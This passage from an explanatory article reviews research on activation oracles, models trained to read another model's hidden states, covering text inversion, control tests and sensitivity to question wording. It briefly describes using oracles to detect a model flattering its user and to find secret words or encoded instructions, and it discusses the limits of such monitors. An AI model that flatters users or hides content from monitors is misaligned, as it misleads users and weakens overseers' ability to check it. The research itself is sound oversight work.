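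The new questions also changed the style of the answers. The specificity score rose from 0.076 to 0.205 over all the changes. Invented details became more common at first, which Bauer and colleagues attribute to the oracle making more specific claims that a judge could mark as wrong. The later changes reduced them.

Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal. Language-model judges are unreliable on open answers, and the researchers warn that several of their measures are sensitive to phrasing. They also trained oracles on narrow tasks, and these oracles could match simple linear probes but never clearly beat them.

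### Reading the state or reconstructing the text

An oracle can give a correct answer without reading anything about the model's reasoning. Suppose a model is solving a word problem and the researcher asks the oracle what the model will do next. The oracle may recover the nearby words from the hidden state, infer the problem, and answer as any reader of the problem could. Bauer and colleagues call this text inversion.

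The original training encourages text inversion, since 600,000 of the million examples train the oracle to predict neighbouring tokens. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many apparent successes to text inversion. It also notes that the oracle is a capable language model, so it can sometimes answer from its own knowledge.

An oracle that reconstructs the source text is still reading the hidden state, because it gets the words from that state. Reconstruction becomes a problem when the researcher already has the text and wants to know something that isn't in it. The secret-word test largely avoids this, because the word appears nowhere in the source prompt. The encoded-instruction test is weaker, because the source prompt contains the encoded string, which an oracle could in principle recover and then decode.

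A more direct test in AObench takes states from the same tokens after different earlier texts and checks whether the oracle's answers differ meaningfully. If the oracle were only repeating the tokens at the inspected positions, its answers would stay the same. The new recipe improved results on this test. The answers could still differ because the oracle reconstructs some of the earlier text, so the test doesn't rule out every form of inversion.

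Bauer and colleagues also tried the most demanding control, a model trained on the same tasks but given the full preceding text instead of the hidden states. It performed about as well as the oracle. They ran this only once, early in the project, and don't consider it strong evidence. If the result held up, oracles would add little to monitoring a model whose text is available, though they could still show what a particular state contains.

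Giving the oracle more hidden states can improve its answers, but it weakens the test by making the surrounding text easier to reconstruct. When Bauer and colleagues asked the original oracle why Qwen3 8B was about to change its line of reasoning, the oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with the last token's state and 2.10 with the states of the last 50 tokens. The second score was higher than Qwen3 8B's own when it answered from the full text. Extra states also reduced invented details. The original training used single states for most of the yes/no examples to limit reconstruction.

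### Less tuning, but the same kind of dependence

A researcher with a trained reader doesn't have to invent demonstrations or a placeholder, and one fixed question may be enough. But the readings still depend on wording. In the earlier test with four rewordings, the trained reader lost more accuracy on average than the untrained method, although both losses were small. Jo's car-wash experiment also used a trained oracle, and its accuracy depended heavily on the question.

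Some of this sensitivity comes from how the oracle converts its scores for "Yes" and "No" into an answer. Bauer and colleagues tested whether the original oracle could detect when a model was flattering its user. It tended to answer "No" and got only 50% of yes/no questions right, no better than chance. When they ranked the cases by how strongly the scores favoured "Yes" over "No", a flattering case ranked above a non-flattering one 83% of the time. The ranking was also less sensitive to phrasing than the answers were. For yes/no questions, comparing scores across states can therefore remove part of the dependence on wording without new training.

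The rest is harder to remove because it comes from what the reader learned to do. Training can favour one question format over another. When the researchers varied the Claude Haiku 3.5 oracle's learning rate, which controls the size of each training update, its results on yes/no and open questions sometimes moved in opposite directions.

Training can also leave an oracle with blind spots for particular concepts. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes such blind spots in fine-tuned oracles and distinguishes what a state represents from what an oracle can put into words. If an oracle has a blind spot for a concept, rewording the question may not help.

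The evidence therefore suggests that a trained reader's answers depend mostly on its training questions and labels rather than on the prompt. The training data affects every later reading, and a user can't see its influence by looking at the prompt. This influence is easier to test for than to remove. A researcher could train two readers on the same states with different sets of questions, then ask both the same new questions in several wordings. If the answers differed more between readers than they did across wordings within either reader, the training data would matter more than the prompt.
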